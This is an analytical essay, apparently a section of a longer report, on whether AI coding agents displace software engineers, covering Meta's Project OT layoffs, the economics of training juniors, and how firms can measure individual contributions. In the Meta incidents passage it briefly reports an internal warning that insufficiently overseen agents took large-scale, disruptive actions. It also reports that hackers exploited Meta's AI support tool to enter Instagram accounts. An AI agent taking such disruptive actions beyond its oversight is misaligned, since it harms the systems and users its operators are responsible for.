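Narayanan and Kapoor think mass layoffs won't come even if agents become much more capable. They compare software work to a sandwich. The bread is deciding what to build and delivering it, which includes testing, integrating and taking responsibility for the result. The filling is execution, which means designing and writing the code. They argue that AI has reduced the work of execution but left the rest much as it was.

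Their reasons go beyond the limits of current agents. Once an agent can make a kind of decision, every competitor's agent can make it too, so a firm has to find its advantage in harder decisions that still need people. Society can also require a person to answer for important software, for instance through liability law, however good agents get. They expect the engineer to become something like a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

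Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect even perfect, instant execution to change little from here. As evidence that coding was never the main constraint, they cite a review of studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on it. The two ends of that range support quite different conclusions. If coding takes 9% of an engineer's time, making it instant lets them produce about 10% more. If it takes 61%, they can produce about 156% more, even if deciding and delivering don't change. In that case, the industry would need 38% fewer engineers with a demand elasticity of 0.5, or 60% more with an elasticity of 1.5.

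The best reply to their argument is that a firm can keep people in charge of deciding and delivering without keeping very many of them. One engineer can be responsible for the work of four agents, or of forty if a rough check is enough. At the company that let AI take over much of its code review, AI could do some of the work that had seemed to need people. People were still responsible for the software, but they reviewed a smaller share of the changes, with no obvious rise in faults.

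Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that demand for software will grow so much that even a thin layer of human work will employ more engineers in total. That may be true, but it depends on the elasticity of demand. Resistance to automation guarantees that some engineers will have jobs, but it doesn't determine how many. The history of programming supports Narayanan and Kapoor only if demand responds to the next fall in cost as strongly as it did to earlier ones.

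Their argument gives engineers who only prompt little reason to feel secure in either case. They say companies can't ship serious software by hiring people who don't review what an agent produces, and they expect some engineers to do badly even if the profession grows.

### Who trains the next senior engineers

One reader of the essay replied that demand for junior engineers is falling dramatically, so in five years there won't be enough seniors to decide and deliver. Engineers mostly learn to decide and deliver by executing first. For example, an engineer who has spent a week tracing a billing fault will think of edge cases such as 31 January the next time someone asks for a pause button.

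Firms used to get this training cheaply because juniors did useful work while they learned. In a hypothetical firm, a junior costs $250,000 in pay and supervision over two years. Over the rest of their engineering career, their work is worth $120,000 more than their pay, but they have an even chance of leaving for another employer as soon as training ends. An AI agent takes over $50,000 worth of the junior's routine work at almost no cost.

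| | Without an agent | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the junior's work during training | $220,000 | $170,000 |
| Net cost of training | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| Later gain the training firm can expect | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Training firm's overall result | $30,000 gain | $20,000 loss |
| Overall result for all employers together | $90,000 gain | $40,000 gain |

When a firm can use an AI coding agent, it does better not to hire a junior engineer, although employers as a group would still gain if it did. Each firm would prefer that another firm did the training. If they all stop training juniors, they will later compete for the same experienced engineers, and a firm that never trained anyone will be no worse off than one that trained dozens and lost them.

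Juniors could close the gap by accepting lower pay in return for training, since they keep the skills when they leave. A pay cut of $10,000 a year would let the firm in the example break even. So far there is little sign that juniors are accepting lower pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear relationship between AI exposure and starting pay for young workers, although pay can take years to adjust and their data exclude bonuses and shares.

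In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) studied this in South Korea, where large technology companies have mostly stopped recruiting junior engineers in yearly groups. In March 2026 they interviewed six engineers with at least six years' experience and eight students or recent graduates who had not yet started work. A startup founder had let many juniors go in late 2025 and noticed "no impact whatsoever". The founder doubted that a junior could do anything better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won, but called the question of who would become the next senior a serious problem that nobody had a solution to. This roughly matches what the example would predict, because the founder sees the shortage coming but has no reason to be the one who prevents it.

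Most of the senior engineers said AI had let them do work themselves that they would once have given to juniors. An engineer at a large company disagreed, saying juniors there did much the same work and learned much the same things as before, but now used AI. Yu and Moon tentatively suggest that formal training programmes protect junior work from being judged only on speed. Larger firms may also be able to keep more of the people they train, which would make training worth paying for.

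The problem may begin before anyone applies for a job. One student tried to do assignments without AI but gave up because everyone else was getting nearly perfect marks with it. Another said they had seen only good examples, so they didn't know what bad ones looked like. An experienced engineer made nearly the same point, saying that seniors know how work should not be done and that juniors can no longer learn this from bad examples.

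Yu and Moon recruited all 14 people through their own contacts, and none of the younger group had worked as an engineer beyond internships. The interviews help explain how a firm might stop training people, but they can't show how many firms have. Some young engineers will also learn elsewhere, including by starting companies, where having no senior colleagues gives them a lot of practice at finding out what goes wrong. SignalFire found that students from the top 20 US engineering schools were twice as likely to become founders as they were at the market's peak in 2022.

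A shortage of experienced engineers would take years to appear. In the Copilot study, junior software engineers were on average about five years past their first degree and experienced ones about nine, so firms may not need the graduates they turned away in 2024 until around 2030. By then, agents may do enough of the senior work that firms don't need them. If agents can't, experienced engineers will become scarce and expensive. Firms will then have a reason to train people again, but the new recruits will need several years before they can help.

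## Layoffs that employers attributed to AI

The fall in demand for engineers has so far hurt applicants more than people who already have jobs. But in 2026 some large companies dismissed thousands of employees at once, either citing AI or planning the cuts around what they expected it to do. The best-documented case is Meta. Katie Paul's Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), draws on internal documents, recordings and conversations with more than 20 people who knew how the company worked.

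### Meta's Project OT

In January 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his senior executives drew up Project OT (Organization Transformation), a plan for AI agents to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees while smaller groups of highly skilled staff supervised the agents. Executives explored scenarios that would shrink many teams by as much as 60%, partly by moving people to new units. One human resources executive projected layoffs at least as large as those of three years earlier, when Meta cut about 25% of its staff. Meta planned to restructure in May and again in November, close vacancies, and push out people it considered poor performers.

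A team that loses 60% of its people can keep up its output only if everyone who stays does 2.5 times as much. Meta had tried something similar on a small scale the year before, when five teams, each with two or three engineers and a designer, used AI tools to build prototypes in four weeks, according to TechSpot. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* recounts that Meta then encouraged other units to replace teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five "builders". But prototypes are easier to build than finished software because they only have to work in a demonstration. A team could prototype the pause button without finding out what happens to a customer who pauses on 31 January.

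On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November layoffs. The next day Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its staff, and the same week moved 7,000 people into AI roles, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026). Channel Dive reports that managers and software engineers were hit hardest.

The transfers at Meta mattered as much as the layoffs. *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, estimates that Meta dismissed about 10% of its engineers and moved another 20–30% of those in infrastructure and product teams to labelling data for AI training. Some teams shrank by 30–40% and struggled with their workloads. Their reductions were half to two thirds as large as the most drastic cut executives had considered, even though the November layoffs never happened.

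Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed course. Employees were in open revolt by then, and favourable answers in Meta's staff survey fell from 74% to 55% over the period. Some investors doubted that the spending on AI was paying off, and internal data suggested that agents were raising productivity less than executives had hoped. The cancelled layoffs are only weak evidence that agents couldn't do the work, because Zuckerberg may mainly have wanted the remaining staff to stay.

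### What Meta got for the extra code

In early June, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, gave staff two figures comparing the company's code with what reached users. *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports them alongside two internal figures on failures.

| Measure | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
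| Changes that reached users as new or upgraded features | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Staff time spent resolving them | Up to +70% |

In accounts of the investigation, Cornelißen and Politis give the last figure as 70%, while Tina (2026), in *Meta用一整年证明Agent无法取代员工*, gives "as much as" 70%, so it is safer to treat 70% as an upper limit. Meta declined to comment on the incident figures, according to TechSpot.

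The first two figures describe different work, so they don't establish that most of the new code was useless. The 220% covers the software and infrastructure that Meta's own staff rely on, and much of that code was never meant to reach users as a feature. Some of it may have made systems cheaper to run and some may have been clutter, but the figures don't show how much of each there was.

The 36% is a decent result, close to the 30% rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues estimated for developers on GitHub. If features are a fair measure of output and Meta's workforce had stayed the same size over the year, the company could have shipped its old number of features with about 26% fewer people. That is roughly the cut the human resources executive projected, but far below 60%.

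Even 26% looks optimistic once incidents are counted. Suppose a team of ten spends a tenth of its time on incidents, which is one person's full-time work. If incidents increase by 70%, they will take the work of 1.7 people. Ten people can absorb that, but if the company cuts the team to four, incidents will take up more than 40% of their time. Gergely also points out that a healthy on-call rota, in which engineers take turns responding to alarms, needs at least six people. A pod of three to five is too small to staff one.

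Agents probably caused some of the incidents. In April, before the layoffs, an internal Meta post warned that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". In June, hackers used Meta's AI customer support tool to get into well-known Instagram accounts, including a dormant one from the Obama White House. But by June Meta had moved or dismissed many of the people who knew its systems, and the yearly totals don't distinguish incidents caused by agents' mistakes from those caused by the loss of these people.

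Incidents also rose much less than code changes did. If both figures covered the same systems, incidents per change would have fallen by more than half. On-call engineers still had more incidents to handle, but the figures are not evidence that the average change had become more dangerous.

Meta confirmed that Project OT existed and told Reuters that it was a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff to priorities such as producing training data for AI models. It acknowledged scenarios that cut some teams by up to 60%, but said these always included the option of moving people to other work and left out several major units. It also said it never meant to cut 60% of its whole workforce. "We didn't move forward with every scenario from the exercise," the company said.

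This reply is partly plausible. A company can explore a drastic option without intending to choose it, and the 7,000 transfers show that redeployment did happen. However, Meta was still planning layoffs for November until the night before the May cuts, so the exercise was more than hypothetical.

### How Meta chose people

Meta's plan took some account of individual performance. The company pushed out people it considered poor performers and created a human resources tool to identify "Irreplaceable Talent", including hypothetical "10X" performers. It meant to spend some of the savings from job cuts on large pay packages for top AI engineers, according to TechSpot. These measures concerned the strongest and weakest performers, but most engineers fall between the two.

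For everyone else, their unit may have mattered more than their performance. Meta left several major units out of the most drastic scenarios, while some engineering units lost up to 30% of their staff to transfers and layoffs by the end of May. Gergely spoke to teams whose key engineers had moved to data labelling and taken essential knowledge of the systems with them. Meta may not have known who held that knowledge, or it may have known and wanted those engineers on AI training anyway, since the company says data from the new unit helped train a model it released in July.

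In a lawsuit, 26 employees allege that AI systems compiled Meta's list of people to dismiss, according to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026). Arise News' *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave* quotes Meta as saying that "performance rating and promotion decisions were and are made by people, not AI", but that statement doesn't mention layoffs.

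Even when a company says it based layoffs on performance, outsiders can't easily verify the claim. Meta said its early 2025 cuts removed low performers, but Nolan (2025) reports in *Meta’s ‘low performer’ layoffs disputed by fired staffers and criticized by experts* that some of the people dismissed disputed this. Meta had a reason to prefer its description, since it reassures remaining staff, and the dismissed employees had an equally good reason to reject it.

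After the May layoffs, Zuckerberg told staff that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year". Meta let some of the reassigned engineers return to their old teams. According to Paul, in *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift*, Zuckerberg also admitted mistakes in the reorganisation and planned to reduce the number of people reporting to each manager. In the new AI engineering unit, that number had reportedly been as high as 50.

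The accounts of Project OT don't mention rehiring people who lost their jobs, which is different from letting transferred engineers go back. After an earlier round of cuts, of about 25% of its staff in 2022 and 2023, Meta hired enough people to return to its 2022 headcount by 2025, according to Gergely. But the company may have wanted different people, so this hiring may not have helped those it dismissed.

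Meta also hasn't abandoned the idea behind the plan. At least 11 units had adopted pods by June. In July, Zuckerberg told employees that agents had not "accelerated" as fast as he had expected, but that he expected improvement within three to six months, which is January 2027 at the latest.

### Block and Oracle

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, cut about 4,000 people, or 40% of its workforce, in February 2026, according to Gergely. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that "intelligence tools" had changed what it takes to build and run a company, The American Bazaar reports. For Block to maintain its previous output, each remaining employee would have to do 67% more work, compared with 11% more at Meta after its 10% cut.

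An increase of 67% is well above what the studies of finished software have found, although Block's staff do many things besides making software. The company could also have decided to do less, for example by dropping an unprofitable product. The layoffs would be evidence that AI can replace the people who lost their jobs only if agents took over their work.

Oracle cut 21,000 employees and cited "the adoption and deployment of AI technologies", according to Channel Dive. That phrase could mean that agents now do the work, or that Oracle needs the money to build data centres for its AI customers.

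Neither Gergely's account of Block nor Channel Dive's account of Oracle breaks the cuts down by role, explains how the company chose whom to lay off, or mentions rehiring. The two cases show that large employers are willing to cite AI for very large layoffs, but without those details, the cases are nearly useless for working out which engineers are at risk.

### Whether AI was the real reason

An employer that attributes layoffs to AI may mean that AI agents already do the work, that it expects them to, or that it wants to spend the money on AI instead. It may also cite AI to make an ordinary cost cut seem forward-looking. What happens before and after a layoff should differ depending on which explanation is true.

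| Reason for the layoff | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Agents already do the work | The tasks moved to agents before the cut, and the remaining staff keep up without replacements or contractors |
| The company expects agents to do the work | The cut came before the gains, and the company rehires or drops work if they don't arrive |
| The company wants money for AI | AI spending rises as jobs go, including jobs that agents can't do |
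| The company had hired too many people | Headcount had grown faster than the work, and the company would have cut jobs without AI |
| The company wants to please investors | Executives stress AI to shareholders but can't say which tasks it has taken over |

Meta's plan fits the second explanation best. Executives decided in January how much smaller teams might become, well before they had evidence that agents could take over work on that scale. When the gains turned out smaller than they had hoped, the company called off the rest of the layoffs, although it also had other reasons. Engineers can therefore lose their jobs because executives expect agents to do the work, even if the agents can't do it yet.

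Meta's layoffs could cover very little of its AI spending, though the need to pay for AI is a popular explanation for them. The company plans to spend at least $130 billion in 2026 on AI chips and other infrastructure. Analysts expect this to use up its operating cash for the year, according to Politis. If each of the 8,000 jobs cost $400,000 a year in pay and overheads (an invented but generous figure), cutting them would save $3.2 billion a year, or about 2.5% of the planned spending. Dismissing all of the roughly 75,000 people who Gergely says work at Meta would save $30 billion, less than a quarter of it.

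Spending on AI could still have contributed to the layoffs. A company short of cash looks for savings everywhere, and $3.2 billion would pay for many top AI engineers. The transfers fit this explanation better than the layoffs do, because they moved thousands of existing employees to AI work.

Over-hiring is harder to rule out. Meta had rebuilt its workforce in only about two years after the previous cuts, so it might have over-hired again. But Gergely notes that Meta's revenue and profits were at record levels, which makes it less likely that it had run out of useful work for its engineers.

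Investors seem to reward some of these announcements. The American Bazaar cites a post claiming that Block's share price surged after the cut and that Wall Street rewards companies for reducing headcount, but it describes these claims as unverified. A share price should also rise if AI can do the work of 4,000 people, because the company would save their pay without losing any of their output. The market's reaction therefore doesn't show why Dorsey made the cut.

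Kara Dennison, a careers adviser at Resume.org quoted by daily.dev, says companies cite AI because it signals innovation, while admitting to financial strain worries investors, employees and customers. She adds that trust erodes quickly if a company blames AI but the workload doesn't change. Employees can easily notice this, because if an agent has really taken over a dismissed colleague's tasks, those tasks shouldn't be assigned to someone else the following week.

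But employers can also play down AI's role. When Reuters reported in March that Meta was considering layoffs of 20% or more, the company called the report "speculative", and executives told senior managers to say that jobs would "evolve". A company trying to impress shareholders with AI layoffs would be unlikely to keep them secret. Meta needed to keep its employees calm, many of whom already suspected that they were training their replacements.

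### What counts of AI layoffs leave out

These motives make it hard to count the jobs that AI has eliminated, and available totals often include layoffs made for other reasons. Early in 2026, the tracker Layoffs.fyi had recorded more than 40,000 layoffs at 71 or more technology companies, according to daily.dev. That total covers layoffs for every reason and is now well out of date. Meta, Block and Oracle alone account for about 33,000.

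A count based on employers' public explanations would include Block's 4,000 layoffs and Oracle's 21,000. It might also include Meta's 8,000, depending on how the person counting interpreted the company's statements, which would raise the total by about a third. Such a count also attributes each company's layoffs either entirely to AI or not at all. If agents had replaced 2,000 of the people Oracle dismissed and the other 19,000 had lost their jobs to cost-cutting, it would still attribute all 21,000 layoffs to AI.

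A Resume.org survey found that 55% of US companies planned layoffs in 2026, with AI the main driver in 44% of cases, according to daily.dev. If the 44% refers to companies that planned layoffs, about a quarter of all companies surveyed planned to dismiss people mainly because of AI. But companies may not carry out their plans, as Meta did not carry out the layoffs it planned for November. Such a survey also gives equal weight to a company that intends to dismiss two people and one that intends to dismiss 20,000.

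Layoff counts also omit less visible ways of cutting jobs. Project OT included closing vacancies and pushing people out for poor performance, neither of which would necessarily appear in an announcement. The firms that Raymond and Dillon studied reduced hiring with no detectable rise in separations, so they might not appear in a layoff count. Blaming AI for other cuts could inflate the totals, while unannounced AI-related cuts could make them too low, and there is no good reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

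### Whether anyone singled out engineers who only prompt

None of these cases shows an employer identifying engineers who only prompt AI tools and dismissing them for it. Meta's plan to push out poor performers may have affected some of them, but it would also have affected engineers who used agents carefully and were slow, or who barely used agents.

The closest thing to evidence suggests that heavy AI use may have protected engineers from layoffs. *Meta's AI Layoff Algorithm Reportedly Ranked Workers With Medical Conditions For Termination* (Saleem, 2026) reports that some of the employees suing Meta allege that productivity and AI use were factors in their selection, and that this put people with medical conditions at a disadvantage. Someone on medical leave writes few prompts, so if the allegation is true, low AI use counted against people. An engineer who spent all day prompting an agent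 could then have looked safer than a colleague who stopped to check the results.

Smaller teams may eventually expose engineers who mostly prompt AI tools. In a team of four, the other three would probably notice if someone passed on code without understanding it, especially when that person had to respond to an overnight alert. But when a company sets a layoff target for each unit, the layoff can happen long before whoever draws up the list learns what those colleagues know. A careful engineer in a unit that has to lose 30% of its people may be at greater risk than one who only prompts in a unit with no planned cuts.

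## Why one engineer's contribution is hard to separate from the team's and the tool's

Even a firm that wanted to base redundancies on contribution, and had time to ask everyone's colleagues, would find it difficult. It mostly sees finished software, which is usually the work of several people and at least one agent. For the pause button, one engineer might ask the finance department about refunds, another might prompt the agent, and a third might catch the fault with 31 January during review, but all their work would go into a single button.

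### What a team's output reveals about its members

Economists were studying this problem long before coding agents existed. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Their employer can weigh the cargo at the end of the day but can't tell from the weight how much each man contributed, because they lifted every piece together. Alchian and Demsetz called this team production. According to *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams*, a later reply, they argued that measuring each person's contribution may cost so much that employers will monitor and pay for effort instead.

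Monitoring effort is reasonable when effort is visible, as when two people carry a crate. It is harder to judge the effort of an engineer watching an AI agent work, who may be checking every line or not paying attention. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), which draws on what workers told Claude about their jobs, argues that workplaces organised around finished output make it easy to hide who did the work. The workers' accounts don't show what managers or colleagues noticed.

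The reply to Alchian and Demsetz also distinguishes contributions that are expensive to measure from those that are impossible to measure because they arise only when people work together. A firm could learn what it would lose without an engineer by giving them three months' leave and seeing what went wrong. But if two engineers find a solution that neither would have found alone, monitoring can't reveal how much of it belongs to each, because there is no such fact.

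A firm that can't tell who did what could divide the team's output among its members. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, explains why this encourages free riding. Suppose five engineers share the value of their software equally, and one of them could spend an hour testing a change. The test would save the team $300, and the engineer would do it for anything over $100. Their share of the saving is only $60, so they skip the test, although it would have left the team $200 better off even after paying the engineer $100 for the hour.

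Dividing the money differently doesn't solve the problem. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes, works through the proof. Engineers will put in the right amount of effort only if each receives the full value their extra effort adds. In the example, that means $300 for whoever does the test. But the firm sees only the total and can't tell whose effort raised it, so it would have to pay all five engineers $300 each, or $1,500 for a $300 gain. A team that shares out exactly what it produces can't pay its members this way unless it has only one.

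One solution is to pay each engineer a fixed bonus if the team reaches its target. If the team falls even slightly short, the owner keeps all the bonus money. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that this doesn't generally work when people dislike risk, as many people do. Rasmusen also analysed a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member of the team when output is low. This contract has some attractive mathematical properties, but a firm that offered it would probably struggle to recruit engineers.

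One engineer's contribution is also harder to detect in a larger team. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, found that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the employer sees only joint output. If one of three equally productive engineers stops working, output falls by a third, which is easy to notice. If one of thirty stops, output falls by about 3%, which could also happen in an ordinary bad week.

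### Two answers for the same team

A firm could know exactly what every combination of people would produce and still get two different answers about what one of them is worth. In an invented example, two engineers share an AI coding agent. One, the specifier, works out what the software should do and can also prompt the agent, while the other, the prompter, only prompts. With the agent, the specifier alone would produce 80 units of value a month, the prompter alone 40, and both together 90.

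The firm's output would fall by 10 without the prompter and by 50 without the specifier. These marginal contributions add up to 60, although the pair produces 90, because each engineer can partly cover for the other.

The Shapley value divides the whole 90 among the team's members. Each member's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

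| Order of joining | Specifier adds | Prompter adds |
|---|---|---|
| Specifier, then prompter | 80 | 10 |
| Prompter, then specifier | 50 | 40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 65 | 25 |

Suppose each engineer costs the firm 20. Dismissing the prompter would save 20 and lose only 10, even though the prompter's Shapley value of 25 exceeds the cost. The marginal contribution is therefore the right measure for a redundancy decision. The Shapley value is more suitable for dividing a bonus, because it allocates everything the team produced and the prompter's share isn't reduced for happening to join second.

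The Shapley value also depends on whether the agent counts as a member of the team. Suppose that without the agent, the specifier would produce 30, the prompter 10, and both together 40, and that the agent would produce nothing alone. Averaging over all six orders now credits the specifier with 45, the agent with 30 and the prompter with 15. The prompter's credit falls from 25 to 15 even though nobody works differently. Losing the prompter would still reduce output by 10, since the firm would keep the agent either way.

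Marginal contributions can mislead a firm that dismisses several people at once. If two engineers understand the billing system and either could look after it alone, losing one might do almost no harm. A list of everyone the firm could spare individually would include both, and dismissing them together would leave nobody who could diagnose billing problems.

### How a tool can blur or sharpen the signal of skill

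The firm doesn't know what other combinations of people would have produced, so it has to judge engineers by visible output, such as finished features, and hope that this reflects skill. Suppose output equals skill plus noise, where noise is everything else that affects output, such as task difficulty, help from colleagues and luck. If skill and noise have equal variance, half of the variation in output reflects skill.

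Now suppose everyone gets an agent that supplies much of what weaker engineers don't know, so that a given difference in skill makes only half as much difference to output. The agent also handles some tasks much better than others for reasons that have nothing to do with the engineer, which doubles the variance of the noise. Variance depends on the square of an effect, so halving the effect of skill cuts its variance to a quarter:

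*Share of variation due to skill = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 2) ≈ 11%*

The opposite happens if the agent amplifies skill enough. The table assumes that skill and noise both follow a bell curve. Its last column gives the chance that the more skilled of two randomly chosen engineers has the higher output.

| | Effect of skill on output | Variance of noise | Variation due to skill | Higher output identifies the more skilled engineer |
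|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 1 | 1 | 50% | 75% of the time |
| Agent levels | 0.5 | 2 | 11% | 61% of the time |
| Agent amplifies | 2 | 2 | 67% | 80% of the time |

If the agent narrows the gap in output between engineers, a firm that keeps whoever produces more will keep the less skilled engineer 39% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. Measuring output for longer would help, because good and bad luck partly cancel out over time, but even if each month's luck were independent of the last, the firm would need eight months of output to learn what it used to learn in one. By then it may well have switched to a different AI model.

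With twice as much noise, the signal improves only if the agent multiplies the effect of skill by more than about 1.4. That probably depends on the work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that AI brings the most consistent gains on structured tasks, while performance gaps sometimes persist or widen on ambiguous ones. An engineer's record on clearly specified tasks may therefore be a weaker measure of skill than it used to be, and their record on vague requests may be a stronger one.

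Job applications provide direct evidence that AI tools can make a person's own contribution harder to identify. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, cite a study estimating that the link between cover letter quality and the chance of a callback fell by half once an AI writing tool became available. Employers gave more weight to applicants' work histories. But an employer has far more information about its own engineers than a cover letter contains.

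Employers may still be able to tell who is skilled when a tool can imitate skilled work. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own, and employers can't tell the two apart. Less able workers buy output, so abler workers have to submit more to stay ahead of them. Employers can still infer ability from how much each worker submits, but unless AI is very cheap, the ablest work harder than they did before it existed. The model assumes that everyone is equally good at using AI. If some mediocre engineers are very good at getting code out of an agent, their output could mislead the firm about how skilled they are.

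Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, are more pessimistic about routine work. In their model, people can raise their measured performance through creative or mechanistic effort. Creative effort helps people with expertise more, while mechanistic effort helps everyone equally and becomes more productive with AI. Once AI is good enough, everyone relies on mechanistic effort and measured performance no longer reveals expertise. Evaluations with a large enough creative component still reveal it.

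To test their ideas, Qiu and colleagues used a language model to identify the creative and mechanistic techniques in nearly 1,500 scripts from machine learning competitions. High-ability competitors used about 50% more creative techniques but about as many mechanistic ones, and they scored about 4% higher. The competitions all took place before ChatGPT, so the results support the prediction that performance reveals ability when AI is weak, but they can't confirm that it stops doing so when AI is strong.

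### Which extra information helps

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved that an additional signal can improve a contract if and only if it contains information about what the worker did that the outcome doesn't. Economists call this the informativeness principle. The signal can be very noisy, provided that it costs nothing to collect and use.

One of the paper's examples is a repairman paid according to how long a machine runs before breaking down. The machine may fail because of a part he maintains or one he can't control. If the employer can find out which part failed, it should pay him more for the same running time when the failed part was one he couldn't control.

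Information about an engineer's circumstances can help in the same way. In the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output much more in newer projects than in older ones. A manager should therefore consider the project's age, even if the engineer had no say in which project they joined. Comparing engineers who got the same new model in the same week also helps, because an improvement in the model raises everyone's output. But once a manager knows which features an engineer finished and how well they work, counting lines of code may add nothing.

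The principle concerns how to pay people, so it applies only partly to choosing whom to keep. Holmström points out in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016) that the employer in the model already knows how hard the worker will try under a given contract, and uses the signals only to make the contract effective. An employer planning redundancies doesn't know this, and wants to know about next year's work as well as last year's. The basic model also has only one kind of effort, so a worker in it can't improve a measure by neglecting other work.

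### When counting one task draws effort from others

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered jobs with several tasks, some of which are hard to measure. They used the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. For engineers, merged changes are easier to count than work such as reviewing colleagues' code, mentoring and preventing failures. If an engineer prevents the billing fault on 31 January, there may be no record of that work because no failure occurs.

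If the firm can count one task perfectly but can't measure the other at all, the model gives a simple rule:

*Best reward per merged change = value of the change − value of the uncounted work it displaces*

Suppose a merged change is worth $400 to the firm and an hour of review or mentoring is worth $300. If each extra change takes half an hour away from that work, the firm should pay the engineer a bonus of $250 for it. If it takes two hours, the firm should charge the engineer $200, because it loses more from the lost review or mentoring than it gains from the change. When the count of merged changes is noisy and engineers dislike risk, the best reward is closer to zero.

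Holmström and Milgrom show that when the unmeasured work is essential and competes directly with the measured work for the same time, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure the other work perfectly. This assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and are willing to divide their time as the employer asks. That seems true of many engineers, but it may not be true of those who have already stopped reading the agent's code.

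Most engineers receive a largely fixed salary, but the problem still applies to them if their firm dismisses people with low counts. Doing so rewards high counts, and keeping a job is worth more than most bonuses. Leaderboards that rank engineers by token use create a similar incentive to run the agent more, whether or not the work needs it.

Holmström describes an extreme case at Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers' performance daily. As the bank raised its sales targets, some managers opened accounts for customers without telling them. The accounts earned the bank an estimated $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. Engineers who split one change into five are doing something much less serious, but they too are putting effort into what is counted instead of into useful work.

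Firms can reduce the problem by putting the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job and the rest into another, as Holmström and Milgrom recommend. One engineer could have targets for running agents on well-specified tasks, while another reviewed changes and handled failures on a flat salary. Nobody would then be tempted to skip reviews to meet a target. But the engineer with targets would mostly be prompting, and the firm could easily measure their output.

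### Whether managers and colleagues already know

Many engineers would say that a firm doesn't need this theory because everyone on a team knows who does the work. This is largely true. Colleagues know who answers questions about the old discount scheme, who can fix the billing system at three in the morning, and whose pull requests frustrate reviewers. The informativeness principle supports using this knowledge, and Holmström noted in 1979 that even casual supervision can benefit both the employer and the worker.

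But managers' ratings are much less consistent than this suggests. *Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) pooled earlier studies in which two people rated the same worker. The correlation was 0.52 between two supervisors and 0.42 between two peers, where 1 means perfect agreement. By this standard, about half of the variation in one supervisor's ratings reflects things another supervisor would also see, so a rating is roughly as informative as output was in the example before anyone had an agent.

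The average rating of five peers has a reliability of about 0.78 if their errors are independent, which is better than one supervisor's. In practice, colleagues talk to each other, and all five may admire the same engineer for submitting many changes, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the Latent Structure of Job Performance Ratings*, analysed why ratings of 4,492 managers by their bosses, peers, subordinates and themselves differed. Raters' personal tendencies, such as being generous or harsh, accounted for 62% of the variation in one data set and 53% in the other. The managers' own performance accounted for only 21% and 25%. These ratings were meant to help the managers develop, and raters might be more careful, or more political, if they knew that someone's job depended on the rating.

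Managers can also be biased when they judge who will be valuable in the future, which is what a firm planning redundancies wants to know. Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue studied almost 30,000 employees of a retail chain in *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*. Women received higher performance ratings than men but lower potential ratings. They later outperformed men with the same potential rating, so the managers had underestimated them.

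None of these three studies covers engineers who work with coding agents, and agents could make managers' judgements better or worse. A manager who reads the code may now have several times as much to read. *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (2025) notes that peer reviews and productivity measures often conflate outcomes with competence, and an agent can produce a good outcome for an engineer who couldn't explain it. But a manager can ask the engineer why, for example, a paused customer keeps access to old files. If the engineer can't answer, the manager has learned something that a count of merged changes wouldn't show.

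Firms might use an AI to rate engineers because it can apply the same standard to everyone, but the engineers might then do worse work. In an online experiment reported in *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), people wrote captions for images, and either a person or ChatGPT evaluated them. Those with the AI evaluator wrote worse captions, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, depending on how the researchers measured quality. Writing captions for strangers is very different from maintaining a billing system, but the result shows that how people are assessed can change the work they produce.

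Even a manager who rates performance perfectly may not know what the firm would lose if someone left. In the shared-agent example, an honest manager could praise the prompter for contributing 25 of the team's 90 units without realising that the specifier could replace all but 10 of those 25. Colleagues may have a better idea of who could be replaced, but if they expect a layoff, they have a reason to exaggerate their own importance. Holmström also warns that comparing people who work together can harm cooperation or lead them to collude.

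Ratings are least useful when a firm has to compare engineers on different teams. If raters' habits explain more of the variation than performance does, a mediocre engineer with a generous manager can easily rank above a good one with a harsh manager. Ranking engineers only within their own team removes the advantage of a generous manager, but it puts the weakest member of an excellent team at greater risk of redundancy than a worse engineer on a poor team.

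## Measuring engineers by code volume and AI usage

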